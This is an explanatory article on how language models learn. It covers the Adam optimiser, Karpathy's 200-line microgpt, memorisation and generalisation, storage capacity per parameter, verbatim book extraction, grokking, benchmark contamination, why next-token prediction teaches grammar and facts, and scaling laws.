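In plain gradient descent, one learning rate serves every parameter, although their gradient entries can differ enormously in size. Adam, the optimiser that Kingma and Ba introduced, adjusts the step for each parameter separately. It keeps two running averages for each one, m for the recent gradient entries and v for their squares. If g is the newest entry, the program updates them as follows:

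m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²

Kingma and Ba suggested 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂, so m mostly reflects about the last ten updates and v about the last thousand. The parameter then changes by

−learning rate × m / √v

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and a correction for the first updates. Both averages start at zero and need time to catch up. Without the correction, the very first step would be about three times too large with the suggested settings. Kingma and Ba found that a similar optimiser without the correction often diverged when β₂ was close to 1.

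Suppose one parameter's gradient entry is 0.001 at every update, while another's alternates between +1 and −1. Plain gradient descent moves the second parameter back and forth in steps 1,000 times as large as those of the first. Adam moves the first parameter by the full learning rate at each update, because m and √v are both 0.001. It hardly moves the second, because the entries cancel out in m but not in v. Step size thus depends mainly on how consistent the recent entries are, and seldom exceeds the learning rate by much. In the example with "lamb", "dog" and "car", Adam's first step would move all six weights by the same distance.

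Adam stores two extra numbers per parameter during training. *Training and Results*, an independent online guide to Karpathy's program, reports that the loss on the same tiny network falls faster and further with Adam than with plain gradient descent. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) describes Adam as still the standard choice for training language models.

It is less clear why Adam works so well on language. One possible reason is that most tokens are rare. According to *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025), a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the thousandth most common token is about a thousand times rarer than the most common one. A rare token is seldom the correct answer, so it seldom receives a large upward correction. Averaging over a big batch dilutes that correction further, but Adam rescales it. Kingma and Ba's experiments fit this explanation.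 On images of handwritten digits, a simple classifier learned about as fast with Adam as with SGD plus momentum, which also averages recent gradients. On film reviews, where most of the 10,000 input words are missing from any one review, it learned faster with Adam.

The rarity of some tokens can't fully explain Adam's lead over SGD in the results of *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025). SGD coped with rare tokens when batches were small, even though the tokens were just as rare, and with large batches it did worse than Adam on common tokens as well. Rarity may therefore contribute to Adam's lead, but only under some training conditions. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* cites work from 2026 that attributes much of the lead to SGD's inability to sustain large learning rates.

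The size of the gradient entries seems to matter less than their sign. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* reports 582 full training runs with different optimisers. One of them, Signum, uses only the sign of the running average of the gradients, so every parameter moves by the same amount. On a language model with 160 million parameters, Signum closed 96% of the gap in perplexity between SGD with momentum and Adam. Even so, Adam needed only three quarters of the training budget to match Signum's performance.

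### The whole procedure in 200 lines

Karpathy published *microgpt* in February 2026 as the smallest complete version of all this that he could write. It is a 200-line Python program that trains a small transformer without ready-made neural network software. Its training text is a list of about 32,000 first names, and its vocabulary has 27 tokens: the 26 letters and a marker for the beginning and end of a name. The name "emma" supplies five questions, four with a letter as the answer and one with the end marker.

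The network has one layer and 4,192 parameters. The sizes in Karpathy's published code show where they are:

| Part of the network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 432 |
| Position embeddings | 256 |
| Attention | 1,024 |
| Ordinary units | 2,048 |
| Output table | 432 |

The parameters all start as small random numbers. At each step, the program takes one name, predicts each of its tokens, averages the losses, runs backpropagation and updates the parameters with Adam. The learning rate starts at 0.01 and falls steadily towards zero, so the parameters change most early in training and only slightly at the end.

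A network that gave all 27 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3. Karpathy's printout starts close to that, at 3.37, because random parameters contain no information about names. After 1,000 steps, or about a minute on his laptop, the loss is around 2.37, which corresponds to a fall in perplexity from 27 to about 11. The loss at each step is noisy because it covers only one name. Kartones's *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT* describes a lightly modified copy that printed 2.65 at its last step.

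The 1,000 steps cover only about 3% of the list, but they are enough for the program to produce plausible names such as "kamon", "karia" and "vialan", even though nobody gave it a rule about vowels and consonants.

According to Karpathy, large language models follow the same basic procedure, with far more data, parameters and hardware. Each step covers millions of tokens instead of one name, and training can occupy thousands of processors for months. The learning rate and other optimiser settings need careful tuning because suitable values depend on the size of the model and of the batch. A mistake can waste millions of dollars' worth of computing, so developers test their settings on smaller models before the full run.

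## Memorising and generalising

Gradient descent can lower a network's loss on the training text in two ways. The network can store particular passages, or it can encode regularities that also hold in other text.

A network generalises to the extent that it performs well on new examples from the same source as its training data. The generalisation gap is its average error on new examples minus its average error on the training examples. A small gap doesn't by itself mean that a network generalises well, because one that answers at random does equally badly on both.

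Memorising is harder to define, since a network can sometimes produce a training text without having stored it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count the bits that a trained network holds about a particular text beyond what general patterns supply. A reference model stands in for the general patterns. If p(x) is the probability that the network gives to text x, and r(x) the probability from the reference model, then

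memorised bits = log₂ p(x) − log₂ r(x)

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose the reference model gives "had a little lamb" a probability of one in a million after "Mary", while the network gives it 0.0081, as in the earlier example. An efficient encoding would need about 20 bits with the reference model and 7 with the network, so the network has memorised about 13 bits. For real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on more data than the network under test, and the count depends on that choice.

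Overfitting means fitting the training examples, including their accidental features, so closely that performance on new examples suffers. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that language models trained repeatedly on invented documents soon recited them, while the models' loss on similar documents outside the training set first fell and then rose. Memorising need not do such damage, since a network can store a poem word for word and still predict other texts as well as before.

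### The held-out test

Measuring perplexity on text kept out of the training data is one kind of held-out test. Developers measure generalisation on other tasks in the same way, with questions the network never trained on. If a network answers 95% of the training questions correctly but only 80% of 1,000 held-out ones, its estimated accuracy on new questions is 80%, give or take about 2.5 points of sampling error.

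The estimate is valid only for questions from the same source. It also becomes too favourable if developers keep adjusting their methods until the score improves, because they are choosing methods that happen to suit those questions. Developers therefore usually keep two held-out sets, a validation set for comparing settings and a test set for the final measurement.

### A table, a paraphrase and a sum

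A program that only stores every training question with its answer is called a lookup table. It memorises without generalising, so it makes no errors on its training data but cannot answer anything new. It would rarely help with language, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ different four-token texts, and most longer passages occur only once.

Answers to paraphrased questions are harder to classify as memorising or generalising. Suppose the training text contains "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and the test asks for the next word after "The city where Marie Curie came into the world is". The lookup table fails because the wording is different. A network that answers "Warsaw" has generalised across wordings, but it still needed to store the fact, which no general rule could supply. A held-out test that excludes only exact copies would count the answer as generalisation. On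 the measure used by Morris and colleagues, the classification depends on the reference model. A fact that appears on thousands of pages is probably in the reference model too, so it doesn't count as memorised, but a fact from a single page probably does.

A network can solve an arithmetic problem by applying a rule. If it has never seen 4,817 and 2,596 added together and answers 7,413, it can't have recalled the answer. One correct answer could be luck, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and consistently correct answers on a random sample of unseen pairs require some procedure that works on the digits. That procedure might still fail on ten-digit numbers. Morris and colleagues use the example of 2¹⁰⁰ to point out that a correct answer doesn't prove memorisation. Even if the training text contains the question and its 31-digit answer, a model that can multiply could work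 it out.

### Networks that fit meaningless labels

An older explanation of generalisation relies on limited capacity. A straight line can't pass through every point of a scattered cloud, so a line that fits a thousand points well will probably fit new ones too. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the theorem behind this idea. If a learning method can choose only from a sufficiently limited set of functions, its error on the training examples is very likely to be close to its error on new ones.

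In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether this could explain the success of neural networks. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced the label of every training picture with a random one. One cat might now be labelled "truck" and the next "frog", so there was no general rule to learn. They then trained standard networks on these labels without changing the learning rate or any other setting.

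| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three-layer network | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |

The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only modestly longer than with true ones. On new pictures they were right about one time in ten, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network still fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

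The theorem gives no guarantee for a network that can memorise arbitrary labels, because such a network isn't restricted to a limited set of functions. Yet when the same network was trained on true labels with the same optimiser, it classified most new pictures correctly. Its capacity was the same in both cases, so capacity can't explain the difference.

Another possibility was regularisation, a family of methods for discouraging overfitting. Two examples are weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, and training on randomly cropped versions of the pictures. When trained on true labels, Inception classified 89.1% of new pictures correctly with both methods and 85.8% with neither. Regularisation helped, but most of the generalisation happened without it.

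### Why the same networks generalise

Many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly but give different answers on new examples. Most current explanations of generalisation start from the fact that the setting gradient descent reaches isn't random. Suppose a tiny network has two weights and fits the data whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. The settings (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit. If gradient descent starts at (0, 0), it changes both weights by the same amount at each step and ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares, though nobody programmed it to favour that solution. Zhang and colleagues noted that SGD has this kind of bias in all linear models, but the results for deep networks are much less exact.

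Such a preference could also explain why enlarging a network often helps. In a 2019 study that Sterkenburg and colleagues review, Belkin and colleagues increased the capacity of several kinds of model. Error on new examples fell, then rose until the model could only just fit the training data, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. At the peak, so few solutions fit the training data that training has to end at one of them, even if it is erratic. A larger model has more solutions that fit, and some of them are smoother. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) uses the term catastrophic overfitting for the peak, where a perfect fit comes with wrong predictions almost everywhere else. It calls overfitting benign when a perfect fit does almost no harm, and tempered when the harm is noticeable but limited.

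Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that old theorems already cover all this, as long as they measure the simplicity of the solution instead of the size of the set it came from. If a trained classifier compresses to C bits and n is the number of independent training examples, then, leaving out a small term,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

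where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, a classifier that compresses to 10,000 bits has a gap of at most 6 percentage points. At a million bits the limit is 59 points, which is nearly useless. The formula also gives a sensible result for random labels. Each random choice among ten classes takes 3.3 bits to record, so a network that stores them all can't compress to fewer than 3.3n bits. The added term is then larger than 1 for any n, and the formula guarantees nothing. Wilson reports that versions of this bound give meaningful guarantees even for language models with billions of parameters.

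Sterkenburg and colleagues accept these bounds but don't think they settle the question. The bounds are tight only if some highly compressible network fits the data, which Sterkenburg and colleagues regard as an assumption about the data that needs explaining. Simplicity also depends on the description language, since a function that is short to write in one notation can be long in another. A compressible network might fit the data because the world is simple in the relevant way, or because people make data simple by how they collect and sort them, though Sterkenburg and colleagues concede that internet text undergoes little such sorting.

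The two sides therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Wilson's bound can certify that a particular trained network generalises, but it doesn't explain why photographs and sentences allow such compact solutions or why gradient descent finds them.

In *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, Li, Jiang and colleagues derive a generalisation bound for next-token prediction that depends on the number of training sequences, their length and the number of parameters. The networks in the picture experiments had far more parameters than examples, whereas a large language model is pretrained on far more text than it could store.

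### How much a network can store

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model stores by using data without any patterns. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, for a total of 704 bits per sequence. No rule helps predict the next token, so a model can do better than guessing only by storing the sequences.

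They trained small transformers of the GPT-2 type, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on increasingly large collections of these sequences. The models memorised small collections completely. With larger ones, the number of stored bits levelled off at roughly 3.5 to 3.6 per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss parameter settings that would store more.

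Other experiments give lower values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter when they had to memorise random labels. The figure of 3.6 bits applies to one type of model and one task, not to neural networks in general.

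If a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter held for a model with 7 billion parameters, 350 times larger than the largest in the capacity experiment, the model could store about 25 billion bits, or 3.2 gigabytes. At 0.8 bits per parameter, it could store 0.7 gigabytes. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. If each token carried 3.7 bits, the value measured with Llama-3.3-70B for Reddit stories, the training text contained about 22 trillion bits. That is nearly 900 times the higher capacity estimate, which allows 0.004 bits of storage per token.

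Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. As long as the text fitted into a model's capacity, the model mostly memorised it. Once the text exceeded that capacity, the model memorised individual passages less and its loss on new text began to fall. One theory is that a full network can lower its loss further only by using the same parameters for many passages, which works only for patterns that the passages share.

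### Passages reproduced word for word

A network doesn't spread its storage evenly across texts, so the average of 0.004 bits per token is a poor guide to how much it stores of any single one. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters. At about one bit per character, Shannon's estimate for English, 3.2 gigabytes could hold more than 90,000 novels of that length if the network stored nothing else. The network therefore has enough capacity to store a few books completely.

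Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for such books by testing 14 models on 200 books from a collection that several developers are known to have used for training. At closely spaced points in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. They counted any probability above 0.1% as extraction. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.8 would produce all 50 only about once in 70,000 attempts.

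Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It produced an almost exact copy of the entire Harry Potter book when given only the first few words of the opening chapter.

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorisation. Each extra copy of a passage in the training text gives the network another correction in roughly the same direction. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this by rerunning the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with some documents replaced by new ones. They compared the result with the official model, whose training differed only in those documents. A single exposure raised the probability of each token in a document by about 2% on average. For scientific papers, the effect grew almost in proportion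 to the number of exposures, up to the 32 copies they tested. Later training on other text weakened the effect, and documents inserted near the beginning of the rerun kept at most 21% of their peak effect.

Famous books are probably easier for models to memorise because copies and quotations of them are all over the internet, though Cooper and colleagues say it is not fully understood why models memorise some texts and not others. Models also recite more when they are larger or are given a longer opening. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) counts a passage as memorised if a model given 32 tokens of it can produce the correct next 32. Some passages that met this test appeared five times or fewer in the training data.

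A model can complete a passage word for word even when that exact passage was not in its training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained OLMo-2-1B after removing selected passages from its training data, and the new model still completed 74.4% of them word for word. Near-copies that remained in the data may explain some of this. Other passages, such as lists of numbers or standard legal phrases, are easy to continue from general patterns. In the experiments with duplicate-free text, Morris and colleagues found that models trained on enough data completed passages from the training set no more often than passages outside it.

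Developers can reduce recitation by changing the loss. *Apertus* (2025) left some tokens of each passage out of the loss, so the network never received corrections for them and could not learn the passage as an unbroken sequence. Even after 128 exposures to passages from old books, its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters reproduced no more of those passages than of unrelated books.

### Grokking

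Some small networks start to generalise long after they have fully memorised their training data. Researchers call this grokking, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. With 113 numbers instead of 12, there are 12,769 possible additions.

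1. The researchers train a small transformer on perhaps a third of the sums and hold out the rest.
2. The network soon answers all the training sums correctly but almost none of the others. At this point, it has memorised a table.
3. Training continues for many times as long. The errors on the training sums are almost zero, so they hardly change the parameters any more, but weight decay keeps shrinking them.
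4. Accuracy on the held-out sums then climbs within a fairly short period to almost 100%.

Neel Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart in 2023 and found that it was adding angles. For a number a, the network computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a position on a circle. Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so that counting up to 113 always leads back to the start. It then combines the values for the two numbers in the way that school trigonometry prescribes:

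cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. On a clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Wrapping past 12 needs no extra step because a full turn ends in the same direction.

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine is 1, its maximum, when c is the right answer. With k = 1, however, a neighbouring answer scores 0.998, which is too close for a reliable choice, so the network adds up the scores for several values of k. With k = 40, for example, the same neighbour scores −0.61, and only the right answer scores 1 for every k.

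Nanda and colleagues also found that this procedure developed gradually while accuracy on the held-out sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the procedure. A table of thousands of separate answers needs larger weights than one procedure that works for all of them, so weight decay favours the procedure. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* describes the process as a race between memorising and generalising, which take different amounts of time depending on the network's size.

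Large language models train under very different conditions. Modular addition follows one exact rule, and the small network goes through the same few thousand sums again and again. A large model reads most of its text only once or a few times and can't store it all, so it never reaches the stage of perfect recall that comes before grokking. Morris and colleagues use "grokking" more loosely, for the point at which their models had filled their capacity and began to generalise. Beckmann and Queloz see grokking as early evidence that training can replace memorised examples with a compact procedure. They add that in large models such procedures exist alongside stored fragments and rough rules of thumb. The small network proves that the replacement is possible, but researchers have to examine a particular large model to find out whether it has happened there for a particular skill.

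### Test questions in the training text

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions. Because these questions circulate online, they can end up in the training text, which is called contamination. The questions are then no longer held out, and a model may answer them from memory rather than by generalising.

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training text for the test questions. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports a search for matching runs of 13 and of 20 tokens, then compares scores on "clean" questions, with less than 20% overlap, and "dirty" ones, with at least 80%. If a model does much better on the dirty questions, contamination is a likely reason. On the reading test DROP, the paper's larger model may have benefited slightly, but it still scored 81.1 on 5,904 questions with no overlap. A search like this misses paraphrases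 and translations, and outsiders can't do it when a developer keeps the training text secret.

Researchers without access to the training text have to look for traces in the model, such as unusually high probabilities for the exact wording of a question. This hardly works for single documents. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, trained an Olmo 3 model further on over 2.5 million examples and tested 12 detection methods on it. The best method ranked a training example above a comparable unused one only 52.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Banaei and colleagues also had an almost identical model that had not been trained on the documents, but they could still identify only 3.8% of the training documents when allowing 1% false alarms. Combining evidence from several documents works better. With 13 matched pairs of used and unused documents, they had an 80% chance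 of detecting that the collection had been used in training.

Reciting a test's questions can also be a sign that a model saw them in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 benchmarks and four publicly available base models. The researchers showed each model a few questions from a benchmark and let it continue the text. Some models wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with answer options and solutions. The paper proposes that developers also publish a score in which every leaked question counts as wrong.

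Contamination raises scores more when the test questions occur often and late in training. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted benchmark questions with their answers in the training data of OLMo-2-1B. Four copies of each question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points. The model had forgotten much of the planted material by the end of training on 210 billion tokens. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which enough training on fresh text weakened or reversed the effect of contamination.

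Late in training, fewer copies of a test are enough to raise a model's score on it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 14,000 examples that included three copies of each of six benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. But fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples brought the score to 61.2%. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions near the end of pretraining, and their scores rose less than expected.

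A benchmark can lose its value even if no question leaks. When many developers keep whichever methods score best on the same questions, those methods gradually become fitted to the questions, as happens with an overused validation set. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) therefore advises benchmark makers to keep some questions unpublished for later tests.

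## Why predicting text teaches grammar, facts and skills

The loss measures only how much probability a network gives to the next token. It contains nothing about grammar, history or arithmetic, yet networks trained to lower it pick up a good deal of all three. The usual explanation is a short argument:

1. A system can predict some continuations well only if it tracks grammar, facts, arithmetic or what the writer is trying to do.
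2. Training changes the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss.
3. Training therefore favours parameters that do such tracking, provided that the text offers enough examples and the network has enough capacity.

Here, a network "tracks" a property of the text, such as whether the subject is plural, if some numbers inside it vary with that property and later calculations use them. Researchers call such a pattern of numbers a representation, or a feature.

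Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the first premise with sentences that lack their last word.

| Text so far | Next word | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by | flowers | All three are kinds of flower |
| The room wasn't just big it was | enormous | "Enormous" is further along the same scale |
| The square root of 4 is | 2 | Arithmetic |
| The author of "A Room of One's Own" is | Virginia Woolf | A fact about literature |
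| The professor said that | he | An association of professors with men |

A writer's intentions also affect which words come next. After "I'd love to come on Saturday, but", the next words depend on whether the writer wants to decline or to ask for a lift. CSET compares the network to a person who has to continue a mathematics textbook or an interview with a historian, and who would do better with some knowledge of mathematics or history.

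In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher Pietsch (2026) explains how training could separate the words that matter from those that don't. Suppose the training text contains "The key to the cabinet is", "The key to the cabinets is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". Making "cabinet" plural doesn't change the verb, but making "key" plural does. Pietsch likens this comparison to an experiment in which a scientist varies one circumstance at a time, and he argues that the need for such comparisons is why language models need text from so many contexts.

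The comparison also explains the last row of the table. If the training text calls nearly every professor "he", it has few contrasting sentences from which the network could learn to separate the job from the pronoun, so the network learns the association as readily as it learns who wrote a book.

### Where the argument can fail

The first premise is easy to overstate, because a network can often predict just as well with a simpler method. "The square root of 4 is 2" appears in so many places that a network can memorize it, whereas it would need to calculate the square root of 1,522,756, which is 1,234. Similarly, matching the verb to the nearest noun gives the right answer in most English sentences, so a network that does this predicts worse only in sentences such as the one about the keys.

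A shortcut can prevent a network from learning the real skill. In a 2024 experiment, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan gave networks a star-shaped map and asked for the route from the centre to a named endpoint. They trained the networks with teacher forcing, which means the networks always received the correct route so far. After the first step, the networks could find each next place by looking up what follows the last one, without using the destination. Only the first step required the destination, and the networks never learned to choose that step better than by guessing.

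A skill may also reduce the loss too little for the model to learn it. Suppose a skill would raise the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9, but only for one token in 100,000. The loss on those tokens would fall by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average loss would fall by only about 0.00002. A batch of four million tokens would contain about 40 relevant examples, and the corrections from all the other tokens could outweigh theirs. The argument is therefore strongest for properties that affect many tokens.

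### Sentiment from next characters

The tone of a product review is such a property. A reviewer who has complained for two sentences is more likely to write "waste" or "returned" in the third. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict each byte, usually a single character, from the bytes before it. The training data had no labels marking reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

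After training the network for a month, Radford and colleagues fed its running summary of a text, a list of 4,096 numbers, to a simple classifier. They trained only this classifier on labelled examples. It was right on 91.8% of sentences from film reviews. The best earlier system, which combined 30 models, had reached 90.2%. The classifier needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat all earlier results.

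Most of the useful information was in a single unit, whose value was high after praise and low after complaints. A cut-off on this value alone classified 92.3% of another collection of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 units.

A unit can correlate with sentiment without affecting the predictions, so Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. The network produced praise ("Best hammock ever!") when the value was +1 and mostly complaints when it was −1, though some of the complaints also contained a friendly sentence. This is stronger evidence for the argument than the classification scores alone, because the network's predictions depended on the unit.

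However, the researchers had chosen the training text because it resembled the test. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the method did slightly worse than a classifier based on frequent words and phrases. Radford and colleagues suggest this is because product reviews contain little about hospitality or location. The network also did poorly at judging how closely related two sentences were when they described pictures, such as one of a sea turtle hunting for fish.

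### What a network learns first

At the start of training, a network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 0.00001. If "the" makes up 5% of the text, the loss gradient for its logit averages 0.00001 − 0.05, and this average is negative in practically every batch. The network can therefore lower its loss quickly by matching each token's overall frequency, regardless of the earlier text.

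The network learns short sequences next. "The" often follows "of", and "Angeles" often follows "Los". Such predictions need only the last token or two, so the network can make many of them with little use of attention. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen observed in 2022 that their models' predictions first resembled the frequencies of single tokens, then roughly those of pairs, and only later became more refined.

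A network can then start to copy from earlier in the same text. After "Captain Brill opened the hatch. The crew waited for Captain", a reader expects "Brill", even if the name is new. In transformers, two attention heads in different layers can together make this prediction.

1. In the earlier layer, a head at "Brill" attends to the token before it and adds to the vector at "Brill" the information that "Captain" came just before.
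2. In the later layer, a head at the second "Captain" has a query that matches the keys of positions preceded by "Captain". It therefore gives most of its weight to "Brill".
3. The value from that position raises the logit of "Brill".

The head in step 2 is called an induction head. Catherine Olsson and colleagues described these heads in 2022 and found that they formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Models with only one layer did not show this change, because an induction head depends on information added by a head in an earlier layer.

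### Features that help only later

Step 1 is hard to explain with the argument from prediction. Knowing that "Captain" came before "Brill" helps little in predicting "opened", the word after "Brill". It becomes useful only when "Captain" appears again, perhaps hundreds of tokens later.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) split the gradient into three parts to trace how training produces these features. Direct learning is the correction a position receives from its own next-token prediction. Pre-caching is the correction it receives from later predictions. Attention uses the vectors at earlier positions, so backpropagation also reaches those positions. Circuit sharing is the remaining part, and it arises because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position. A feature that is useful at one position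 therefore also appears at positions where it has no use.

Rofin and colleagues tested whether pre-caching matters by training "myopic" networks, in which the program blocked corrections from later predictions. In one task, the network was given random tokens and then had to produce the token that had most often followed "A". The myopic networks could not learn this task, which requires two layers working together, much like an induction head.

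The researchers also trained small networks on simple children's stories. The ordinary networks reached a loss of 2.53 (a perplexity of about 13) and the myopic ones 3.29 (about 27). Yet the myopic networks encoded parts of speech and grammatical relations nearly as well. Simple grammar apparently helps predict the next token often enough for networks to learn it directly, while coherent stories need information that helps predict later tokens. The same analysis explains why a network trained on moves in the board game Othello also encodes squares that have no bearing on the next move.

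Retraining a large model in this way would cost too much, so for Google's Gemma 2 the researchers removed features from the finished model and compared how this affected the next prediction and later ones. Features that mainly affected either the next prediction or later ones were more often related to code and other formal text. The balance between the two effects may have been different during training.

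The evidence suggests that pre-caching is not planning. Researchers can partly predict a model's upcoming words from its current vectors. In Gemma 2, the features with large later effects contributed less to these predictions than other features did. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the look-ahead arises because predicting neighbouring tokens requires similar information.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

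Copying from earlier text is a simple case of in-context learning, which leaves the parameters unchanged. A prompt might contain these three lines:

> Lisbon: Portugal
>
> Nairobi: Kenya
>
> Lima:

A large model will probably continue with "Peru". An induction head alone couldn't do this, because "Peru" doesn't appear in the prompt. The model has to combine a fact it learned in training with the pattern of the first two lines. Without those lines, "Lima:" might introduce a weather report or a hotel address.

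Ordinary training text contains many passages that repeat a pattern, such as glossaries, timetables and exercises with worked answers. The first ten entries of a list help predict the eleventh, so a network that uses them gets a lower loss. It can therefore learn to continue a pattern without being trained separately to do so.

Jurafsky and Martin call the solved examples in a prompt demonstrations. One of their example prompts has two solved multiple-choice questions on computer science, followed by a third for the model to answer. Each additional demonstration seems to help less than the one before. Demonstrations with wrong answers can still improve a model's results, so Jurafsky and Martin infer that demonstrations help mainly by showing the task and the format of the answer. When a model appears to learn from a prompt, it may therefore often be using a skill it already had.

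Some tasks need no demonstrations. To judge the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan", a program can put the sentence into the line "The sentiment of the sentence ... is:" and compare the model's probabilities for "positive" and "negative" as the next token. In 2017, Radford and colleagues still had to train a separate classifier for this.

### Why long passages can hold together

A perfect next-token predictor would also imitate whole documents perfectly, because drawing each token from the true probabilities would produce every document as often as it occurs in the source. Real networks are imperfect, and small errors could add up over many tokens. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, training keeps such errors too small for a limited test to detect.

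The test is a program called a distinguisher. It receives a stretch of real text followed by k more tokens, which come either from the same document or from the network. It outputs 1 if it finds a fault, such as a bracket that never closes, and 0 otherwise. If it flags 12% of the network's continuations and 2% of the real ones, its advantage is the difference, 0.10. According to the theorem, minimising the next-token loss can produce a network against which no distinguisher up to a chosen size has an advantage greater than a chosen limit ε.

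The proof turns any successful distinguisher into a better predictor.

1. Suppose a distinguisher has an advantage of α. Multiply the network's probability for every flagged continuation by exp(−α), then rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1.
2. This change lowers the average loss per token by at least α²/4k. With α = 0.1 and k = 10, the reduction is at least 0.00025.
3. A somewhat larger network can carry out both the original prediction and the correction.
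4. If the best network of that larger size doesn't lower the loss by this much, then no such distinguisher exists for the smaller one.

A network that gives 27 symbols equal probability has a loss of 3.3, so its loss can fall by 0.00025 only about 13,000 times. Cao and Vempala choose the network's size at random from ten times that many possibilities, so the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90%. Nobody has to know what the distinguisher detects. Removing any detectable fault, whether in grammar or in the steps of a calculation, lowers the loss.

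The theorem covers recurrent networks, while most large language models are transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, which gradient descent may not do, and it doesn't establish how much text this would take. The test always starts from genuine text, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a model that has already written thousands of tokens of its own.

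The network's size needs to grow only moderately with k, and not at all with the length of the document, but its running time can grow exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some texts. Given "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", a program can easily check an answer by multiplying, but for large enough numbers no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. A model can therefore write fluent text that contains wrong answers when the right ones are much harder to find than to check.

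### How the loss depends on size and data

The third premise of the argument mentions data and capacity. Scaling laws are formulas that relate both to the loss. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

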